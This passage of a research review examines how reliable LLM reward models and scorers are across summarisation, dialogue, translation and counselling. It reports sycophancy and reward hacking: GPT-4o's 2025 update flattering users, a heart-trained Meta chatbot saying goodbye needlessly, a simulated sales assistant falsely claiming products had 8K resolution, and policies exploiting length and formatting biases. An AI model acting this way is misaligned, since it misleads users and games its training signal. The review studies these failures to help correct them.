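Human comparisons gave a more direct answer. Crowdworkers talked to versions of the policy from different stages of training, and their choices showed a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than the reward scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from how the team had calculated the scores. They had used conversations in which other models wrote everything except the last reply, whereas the policies in the human comparison wrote every reply themselves. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, the predicted improvement shrank considerably.

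Adding up score differences may also have exaggerated the prediction if people's choices were less consistent than the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. The rest of the gap probably comes from errors in the reward model.

The team responded by collecting new choices between replies from its latest policies roughly every week and retraining. In a controlled test, policies trained on a mixture of old and new choices beat those trained on the same number of choices, all old. Crowdworkers also preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers caution that this may not hold for real tasks.

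### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It was noticeably more sycophantic, with responses aimed at pleasing people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI gives no results for a version without the new signal, so how much the signal contributed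 is unknown.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of a small share of users given the new version with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

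The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

This failure is harder to prevent than those in summarisation and translation, where people exposed the problem by comparing the new outputs with the old ones. A human comparison is a weak check on a reward if both depend on the same kind of judgement. OpenAI also asked people, but its A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they mostly measured the same immediate approval that the new reward encouraged.

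OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

### Training on users' reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a similar kind of reward, based on the heart, or "Love", reaction that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to get one.

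The model predicted average reactions very well. The researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot, none of them directly trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried those versions.

The team then trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to the Love score. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

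| Weight on Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving, including each time one user typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their replies were about the same length but more cheerful. The biggest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support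 and companionship.

The reward score and the real reaction rate therefore rose together while some conversations got worse. The fall in helpfulness was also measured by a reward model, one trained on expert annotators' choices, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the repeated farewells. Han and colleagues conclude that the Love score mainly captures positive tone and should be used to approve a new version only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

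The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts are associated with people returning. A user whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later. If the return rate would otherwise be 50%, those odds correspond to about 52%. People who like a chatbot may both leave more hearts and come back more often, so the association doesn't show that training for hearts brings anyone back. The A/B test measured hearts, and the researchers warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from replies. Even a rise in retention would not show that the conversations were good for people.

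### Approval and later outcomes

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those that might leave users worse off. In these, a user might come to believe something false, let the chatbot make their moral judgements or hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the risk of false belief, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

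In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of any of these problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Users can give low ratings for harm they have noticed, but they have no reason to do so for a false belief they still hold.

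The comparison is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The higher ratings may partly reflect who has these conversations.

The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's standard reward models gave higher scores to problematic replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to provoke such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model for best-of-n selection. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of problematic ones. The reward model did not show the preference found in users' ratings, but selecting for higher scores did not make the replies safer either. The language model that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

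An experiment with simulated shoppers measured the outcome directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small Llama models to advise a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask. A larger Llama model played the customer and judged the service. The researchers defined the true value of the advice as follows:

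- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would therefore get a value of 0.8.

When simulated customers judged the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on their judgements steadily raised satisfaction. But the true value of the advice fell below zero on average, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products had 8K resolution, when none did. When the researchers let customers learn something about how the purchase had turned out before judging, satisfaction and true value rose together.

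These results show how training on immediate satisfaction can lead to bad advice, but a simulation can't show how often this happens with real users. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, in which training on the delayed judgements improved both participants' outcomes and satisfaction.

Developers still rely on immediate judgements because these are plentiful and easy to collect. *Position* (2026) argues that longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Later ratings also contain less information about individual replies. If a user is unhappy after 30 turns, one rating for the whole conversation doesn't show which reply caused the problem. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) therefore uses the original users' feedback on individual replies, which shows where the problem arose but again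 captures only short-term reactions.

### Counselling over six sessions

Counselling is a demanding test for reward models because a good reply has to fit a course of treatment that lasts for weeks. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. Some cases are real or come from textbooks, others are synthetic, and each has six sessions. The model being tested reads a summary of earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest exchanges, then scores possible replies from the counsellor.

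In each of 6,948 pairs, the better reply is the one the counsellor gave in the original case. The researchers had a language model write the worse reply with a subtle flaw, based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported. Three licensed practitioners judged 200 of the pairs and preferred the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. In a further 6,945 tests, the scorer has to rank the counsellor's reply above all four flawed ones.

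The table shows some of the results. The last column is the pairwise accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is how often a scorer would get four comparisons in a row right if its errors were independent.

| Scorer | Correct pairs | Counsellor's reply beats all four | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (LLM judge) | 78.0% | 73.4% | 37% |
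| GPT-4o mini (LLM judge) | 83.7% | 62.7% | 49% |
| InternLM2-1.8B reward model | 70.5% | 39.5% | 25% |

Any imperfect scorer will fail more often when it has to win four comparisons instead of one, and all of these scorers did better than independent errors would predict. Their lower accuracy against four rivals is therefore weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that scorers struggle with several subtle alternatives. The results are still a useful warning to anyone using best-of-n, because a reward model that is right in 86% of pairs missed the best reply in a third of the tests with four rivals.

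Later sessions were not consistently harder to score. The best reward model's average accuracy rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones, while the LLM judges' results were more mixed. Scorers were better at detecting obvious misconduct, such as judging a client, than gradual harms, such as a loss of hope.

These accuracies are hard to interpret because of how the pairs were built. The better reply always comes from the original case and the worse one from a model instructed to write a flawed reply, so a scorer could do well partly by recognising the style of the originals. That clue would be missing if a developer used the scorer to choose among several ordinary replies from one chatbot.

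The researchers also tested whether reward models that do well on PRMB pick better counselling replies. They sampled 16 replies to each new prompt, had each reward model pick one, and used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to compare the chosen replies with a counsellor's reference reply. The models' ranking on PRMB correlated at 0.70 with their ranking by BERTScore, compared with 0.63 for their ranking on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. The reported p-values correspond to only nine reward models, too few to establish that PRMB is the better predictor.

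BERTScore is also a poor substitute for a practitioner's opinion. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate, and a good reply can differ greatly from the one the counsellor gave. Both rankings also depend on closeness to what a counsellor wrote, so they are likely to correlate somewhat even if neither measures the quality of the counselling. No practitioner rated the replies the reward models selected, and no client went through six sessions with a counsellor trained on the models' scores.

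## Why are reward scores more reliable on some tasks than on others?

The results for summarisation, translation and dialogue are hard to compare because each came from different scorers, raters and outputs. A few studies reduce this problem by running the same scorers on several tasks or in several languages. Their results support two explanations fairly well: scorers make more mistakes when the outputs are close in quality, and they tend to do better on tasks that their training covered. Having a source text to check against seems to help less than one might expect.

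### Training for the task

M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark for reward models by Gureja and colleagues (2025), includes pairs of translations, and a scorer has to give the higher score to the one that people rated higher. Gureja and colleagues had not tried any translation metrics on it, so Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, the small metric from 2022. The table compares CometKiwi with the two models that had done best on the hard pairs.

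| Scorer | German–English | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o by 6 points for English–Chinese but lost by 18 points for Chinese–English. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 pairs per direction. If so, the 6-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the 18-point deficit probably isn't. A small, old metric can therefore match much larger models, but this evidence supports that only for translation out of English. Gehrmann doesn't explain the difference.

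In a SEAHORSE test of whether articles support their summaries, the LLM judges' answers correlated with human answers at 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on SEAHORSE ratings. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given plenty of room to reason, agreed less closely with the human answers than the trained metric did.

This comparison favours the trained metric in some ways. It learned from the same set of ratings, so it may have picked up habits of those raters that have nothing to do with accuracy. The judges could only answer yes or no, which lowers their correlation if the metric gives graded scores. Missing data also limited the judges' test to 7,793 of the 18,330 examples. Gehrmann notes that Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who tested LLM judges on 20 tasks, found low correlations for summarisation, while another 2025 study found that judges could beat dedicated metrics.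 He concludes that it is still unclear whether judges now match dedicated metrics on summarisation. The judges did outperform a general model that tests whether one text implies another, so they may be useful where there are no ratings to train on.

Malik and colleagues provide better evidence that training matters. They trained many reward models while varying the data and the underlying language model. One data set was particularly helpful for recognising unsafe and off-topic answers, and another for recognising factual errors. Combining the two gave the best average score for every underlying model. In mathematics, the underlying model mattered far more than the preference data. Reward models built on a 7B Qwen model, which is itself good at mathematics, beat Llama-based reward models ten times their size.

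### Close calls

The explanation with the most direct support is that reward scores are less reliable when the outputs being compared are close in quality. M-RewardBench divided its translation pairs into easy and hard sets by the difference between their two human ratings. All the models tested were nearly perfect on the easy pairs, but on the hard ones the two best models were right only 61% to 80% of the time. Some of this drop may come from rating errors, which are more likely to reverse the order of two translations when their ratings are similar. The benchmark then counts a correct answer as a mistake.

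Accuracy varies widely between tasks in RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues. In the five tasks below, a scorer has to find the one correct output among four, so guessing gives 25%. The averages and ranges cover the 25 leading reward models and LLM judges the paper lists.

| Task | Fault in the other three outputs | Origin of the faulty outputs | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
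| Precise instructions | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Ordinary model outputs | 41% | 33–55% |
| Mathematics | Wrong answer | Ordinary model outputs | 66% | 53–81% |
| Factuality | Factual errors | Ordinary outputs, and models told to make subtle errors | 72% | 57–83% |
| Focus | Off topic or unresponsive | Models given altered prompts | 87% | 73–98% |
| Safety | They comply when they should refuse | Ordinary outputs, and models given special instructions | 90% | 73–97% |

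All 25 scorers did worst on the precise instructions task. The researchers tried to ensure that obeying the rule didn't make an output worse in other ways, so a correct output may be better than its rivals only in obeying the rule. An off-topic answer or a failure to refuse is much easier to notice. These results fit the idea that scorers struggle when outputs are close in quality, but the tasks differ in many other ways. Faulty outputs that a model wrote under special instructions may also have a recognisable style, the problem that made the counselling benchmark hard to interpret.

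### A source to check and a narrow question

A summary or translation has a source to check it against, so it should be easier to judge than an answer to an open question. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human raters on all three kinds of text. The open questions included a request for a news article about a new shopping complex, and the summaries covered customer reviews in several languages. People rated answers and summaries from 1 to 7 on several criteria, and the LLM judges received the same instructions.

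The table shows how often each of the five large models that judged all three tasks agreed with people when comparing two outputs for the same prompt.

| Judge | Open-ended answers | Summaries | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 57% | 51% | 49% |
| Command A | 57% | 50% | 39% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 49% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 45% | 19% |

These figures are better than they look, because ties count, so each pair has three possible results instead of two. The tasks are also hard to compare because their shares of ties differ, and a judge that rates all outputs as equal is right whenever people gave a tie. This seems to have happened in translation, where nine of the 12 judges scored exactly 37% for English into Egyptian Arabic and ten scored exactly 49% for English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Those numbers are presumably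 the shares of tied pairs. GPT 4.1's 54% for Maasai is therefore only slightly better than calling every pair a tie. Its 47% for Czech is more impressive, since the weakest judge scored 5% there.

Answers and summaries are easier to compare because people rated both from 1 to 7. All five judges did worse on summaries, even though they had the source. The gap remains when both are judged on coherence, where GPT 4.1 agreed with people on 59% of pairs of answers and 54% of pairs of summaries. Of the criteria for summaries, faithfulness to the reviews depends most on the source, but it had the lowest average agreement across the 12 judges, at 42%. Coherence had the highest, at 46%. Differences in the number of ties could account for some of these gaps, but there is no sign here that having a source made judging easier.

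Even when a question has a definite answer in the source, the rater still has to find it, which here meant comparing a summary with reviews in several languages. The human raters often read the reviews in machine translation, which may also have added errors to their ratings. GPT 4.1 also gave perfect marks to almost every summary from four to nine of the 17 systems, so it could not distinguish good summaries from better ones.

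The gap between the two tasks mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged the scores to rank whole systems. The five judges agreed with people on 83% to 95% of system pairs for answers and 87% to 91% for summaries. A developer who only wants to compare systems may therefore find the scores about equally reliable on two tasks, even if their reliability differs more when used for best-of-n selection.

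The evidence on whether narrow criteria make scores more reliable is mixed. For open-ended answers, all 13 judges agreed with people more often about whether an answer followed its instructions than about whether it sounded natural. But scorers did badly on very narrow rules, such as avoiding the letter "u", even though a simple program can check these with certainty. A narrow question seems to help only if the scorer is good at the check it requires.

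Creative writing would be a useful test of broad criteria, since readers may value originality as well as clarity. Of the 100 questions in the study by Kocmi and colleagues, 35 called for creative answers, but the researchers don't report results for those separately, and nobody rated originality. Scorers are plausibly less reliable on creative work, but these results can't confirm it.

### Disagreement and length

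Raters may also disagree more on some tasks than on others, and their disagreement limits any scorer's measured accuracy. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM judges with people on summaries and dialogue. For summaries, PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, agreed with people on 65% of pairs in English and 66% in Spanish, while SEAHORSE raters agreed with each other 63% and 67% of the time, respectively. For dialogue, the model agreed with people on 69% of pairs in English and 62% in Spanish, while earlier studies had found 63% to 66% agreement between people.

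Scorers therefore did about equally well on two tasks where people agreed about equally often. This fits the idea that disagreement limits measured accuracy, though two tasks are too few to prove it. The effect of disagreement is also hard to separate from that of closeness in quality, because people disagree more about similar outputs. Disagreement also can't explain why average accuracy ranged from 41% to 90% in RewardBench 2, where the right answer depends on correctness instead of preference.

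Length is a less well supported explanation. Longer outputs give a scorer more to check, but none of these studies varied length while keeping the task the same. Kocmi and colleagues left out some questions because the answers were too long for people to rate, and limited each set of reviews to 1,500 characters. Wu and colleagues found that a rule based only on length predicted 66% to 71% of people's choices between dialogue replies, about as many as their reward models did. A scorer may therefore do well in dialogue partly because length predicts people's choices there, which would not show that long replies are easier or harder to judge.

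### Moving a reward model between languages

Collecting human ratings in every language is expensive, so Wu and colleagues tested whether ratings in one language could improve outputs in another. They trained separate reward models for summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. Each reward model then scored outputs in the other languages without further training, which was possible because the underlying language models already handled all these languages.

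For summaries, the team used the scores both for reinforcement learning and to choose the best of 64 samples. Native or advanced speakers compared the results with the starting model's outputs, in English and Spanish only. After reinforcement learning, they preferred the new English summaries 61% of the time when the reward model had been trained on English ratings, and 59% to 66% of the time when it had been trained on ratings in another language. The corresponding figures for Spanish summaries were 63% and 61% to 66%. They preferred the summaries chosen from 64 samples 52% to 63% of the time in English and 61% to 69% of the time in Spanish.

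The dialogue results were less consistent, as the same method gave a clear gain in English but little or no gain in Spanish. People preferred the selected English replies 68% of the time with the English reward model and 71% with the Spanish one. They preferred the selected Spanish replies only 56% of the time with the Spanish reward model and 52% with the English one. Each figure comes from about 100 comparisons, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points, and neither Spanish result is clearly better than an even split.

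Wu and colleagues' summarisation results show that a reward model can be useful in a language for which it had no ratings. The researchers suspect that such a model sometimes works better than one trained on ratings in the target language because a policy is less likely to exploit quirks tied to particular words. However, the differences in the human comparisons are too small to establish that it works better.

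It was hard to predict which source language's ratings would work best. The amount of rating data, a language's share of the pretraining text and its similarity to the target language didn't explain how the languages ranked. Accuracy on held-out ratings also predicted the ranking poorly. For summaries, the ranking of source languages by this accuracy had an average Kendall's τ of only 0.1 with their ranking by win rate, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

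The amount of training data may still matter when one language has very little. The English dialogue reward model, trained on about 22,000 comparisons, predicted 76% of people's choices between Russian replies. The Russian model, trained on about 2,600, predicted 64%. The test had only 135 pairs, but the gap is large. All the languages in the study have plenty of text online, and the researchers warn that results could differ for languages with less.

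### Languages with little text

Fongbe has about 2.3 million speakers, mostly in Benin. COMET is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared automatic metrics with native speakers' ratings in both languages. Three people per language rated 50 sentences from each of three systems.

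For Fongbe, human raters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an average of 2.2 out of 5, while GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 got barely more than the minimum of 1. BLEU also ranked Gemini first, but COMET ranked it last of the three. COMET's highest score went to a fourth system, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers had left out of the human evaluation because its BLEU score was close to zero.

Poor reference translations may have contributed. When Adjovi and colleagues checked 50 Fongbe references, they found text in the wrong language and garbled characters, and gave the references an average quality rating of 2.9 out of 5. But BLEU used the same references and still identified the best system, so bad references are probably not the whole explanation.

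The researchers also found that XLM-RoBERTa represents different sentences in Fongbe almost identically, which would make it hard for a metric to tell good translations from bad. But they found the same in Hausa, where COMET's ranking was much more sensible, and they give no figure for a language with plenty of text. In Hausa, COMET and the other metrics scored Claude above GPT-4o Mini, while people rated GPT-4o Mini higher by 4.5 to 4.2, a much smaller gap than the one COMET got wrong in Fongbe.

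Esperanto shows that a metric can work for a language without being trained on ratings of translations in that language. Neither COMET nor MetricX was trained on ratings of Esperanto translations, but the models they are built on were pretrained on text that included Esperanto. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) ranked three systems' translations of 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. The table shows how often each metric agreed with their rankings on which of two translations was better.

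| Metric | Spanish–Esperanto | Esperanto–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52% | 67% |
| chrF++ | 56% | 67% |
| COMET | 60% | 71% |
| MetricX | 66% | 71% |

The learned metrics did better than the overlap measures in both directions. Together with the Fongbe results, this suggests that pretraining on a language matters more than having ratings in it. Esperanto is an easy case, though, because most of its vocabulary comes from Romance languages. All four metrics were less accurate for translation into Esperanto. The accuracy of BLEU and chrF++, which are not trained, fell by 11 to 15 points, at least as much as that of the learned metrics, so a lack of training data probably doesn't explain the drop. The systems may have been closer in quality in that direction, or the one person who ranked those translations may have been less consistent.

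More text in a language doesn't guarantee more reliable scores. CometKiwi did worse on translations into English than into German or Chinese, and the LLM judges in Gehrmann's SEAHORSE test did worst on English. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, GPT 4.1's rankings of translation systems matched people's much more closely for Icelandic than for Japanese, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.93 against 0.76, although far more Japanese text exists. The systems varied more in quality in Icelandic, where people gave the translations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 4.1 and Claude 4 average scores of 78, 68 and 48 out of 100, compared with 86, 84 and 79 in Japanese.

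Both difficulties apply to Maasai. Every judge had a soft pairwise accuracy between 0.50 and 0.62, and the judges are probably weak in the language. The translations were also almost uniformly bad (GPT 4.1's averaged 19 out of 100 and Gemini's averaged 10), so even a judge fluent in Maasai might have struggled to rank them.

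## What raises a reward score without improving the text?

Spurious features such as length and bold text bias reward scores, and averaging over many outputs can't remove this bias. A policy can also add such features more easily than it can write better text.

### How a scorer learns to reward the wrong thing

Training pairs record which output people chose, but not why. If the chosen outputs contain lists more often than the rejected ones, a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring outputs with lists higher. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which is used to train many open reward models. When only one output in a pair had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that scored only the presence of a list would minimise its loss on these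 pairs by adding ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points, for a list, even where the list makes an argument harder to follow.

A slight imbalance in the training data can have a large effect if the feature is easy to detect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied WebGPT, a set of human choices between pairs of answers. People had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the scores of a reward model trained on these choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The model learned little from most pairs. In most of the few pairs it scored confidently, people had chosen the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, they had usually chosen the shorter one.

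A few hundred preference pairs can be enough to bias a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed all pairs containing lists from a training set. The resulting reward model scored the version of an answer with a list higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, that rate rose to 77.5%.

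### Changing one feature at a time

Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove that the reward model is biased. A counterfactual test changes only the suspected feature and scores the output again. If the feature doesn't affect the score, each version should score higher about half the time.

A program can strip out bold text, but adding jargon or padding takes a language model, which may also correct typos or change the tone. To account for these side effects, *RATE* (2024) rewrites each text twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original. Since the model has rewritten both texts, its other changes should affect them about equally.

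*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares an answer with a longer rewrite of the same content and with an off-topic rewrite. The off-topic rewrite should score lower, even if it is longer or more polished.

Some of these features may deserve a higher score because readers value them. Human judgements of the same pairs can show which ones do. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models. For lists, the scores disagreed with the majority choice in only about 15% of pairs, so most of the higher scores were deserved. For jargon and for vague claims, they disagreed in more than half of pairs, which is worse than chance.

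In the same test, people preferred flattering, agreeable answers about 50% of the time. Reward models gave them the higher score about as often, but LLM judges chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. These results depend on the questions, though. The vagueness test used questions about language-processing research, where readers want specifics. People's own choices can also be mistaken.

### Length

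Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from length. They trained policies on three data sets, sorted the outputs into 20-token length bands, and compared scores before and after training within each band. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. Language models imitating human annotators then compared each policy's outputs with the starting model's.

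| Data set | Average tokens before and after training | Share of score gain left at equal length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept outputs shorter, the share was 15%. The automatic judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain the last column. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer outputs than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy added description instead.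 Training on length alone may therefore have improved the text somewhat, but training on the learned reward did hardly any better.

More recent reward models can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking. For each of a set of school maths problems, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column shows the effect of a correction described below.

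| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, did not reliably score right answers above wrong ones of equal length, but it rewarded padding. The other four models penalised padding, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrected. The padded answer was compared with a wrong one, so this penalty differs from the preference a reader might reasonably have for a concise answer. On the more varied outputs in RewardBench 2, all five models still gave longer texts higher scores on average, so a model can penalise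 length on one task and reward it on another.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

For each formatting feature, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers by removing the feature from answers that contained it and leaving the words the same. The table shows how often some of their scorers favoured the formatted version, counting a tie as half.

| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
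|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% |

All four scorers favoured bold text and lists, but two penalised emojis. A developer who checked one scorer against another might therefore notice a policy that overused emojis but miss one that overused bold. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. It had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

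Policies readily learned these patterns. Policies whose new outputs were scored throughout training used more bold text and lists than those trained once on a fixed set of scored outputs.

### Confident wording

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for a bias towards confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to four sets of questions on general knowledge, reasoning and maths. A hedged correct answer should still score above a wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

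On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer higher than a confident wrong one only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher just 2% of the time. This second result shows that the model rewards confidence itself, not just the directness that readers may value in a correct answer. Training a policy on these scores would therefore reward it for sounding certain, whether or not its answers are correct.

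### Agreement, familiar style and rewording

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user, using only questions that the model got right when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with it above the correct answer at rates ranging from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

Resemblance to a particular language model's writing is harder to isolate. The team took 4,800 outputs from 24 language models and measured how predictable each output was to ten models. For each model m, they calculated

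closeness to m = log probability per byte under m − median of the same figure under the other nine models

All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs closer to Qwen2.5-7B's style, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten styles, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1. Closeness to a style was measured by how predictable the text was, after subtracting the predictability that comes from the text being ordinary.

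A simple preference for a reward model's own family doesn't explain the pattern. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores had a correlation of 0.06 with closeness to Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, and 0.17 with closeness to a Llama model. Outputs that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's may also be better, and the study didn't run a counterfactual test of this by rewriting the same content in different styles.

Rewording that keeps the meaning should not change how outputs are ranked. Fein and colleagues reordered the answer options in the question but left the replies to be scored unchanged. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The difference was 2 points on MMLU and zero on another set. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) found in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that reward models made more mistakes when responses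 contained padding, repetition, capitals or misspelt harmful words. Neither study tested ordinary paraphrases, so it remains uncertain how much those change scores.

### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over examples with the feature, such as padded answers, and over examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

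corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

With α at 1, the correction removes that part completely. Suppose h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0). The corrected list is (0, 4). If the last layer multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 1, the score falls from 5.5 to 4.0. The correction can work in either direction, so it reduced both DeBERTa's preference for padding and the newer models' dislike of it. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

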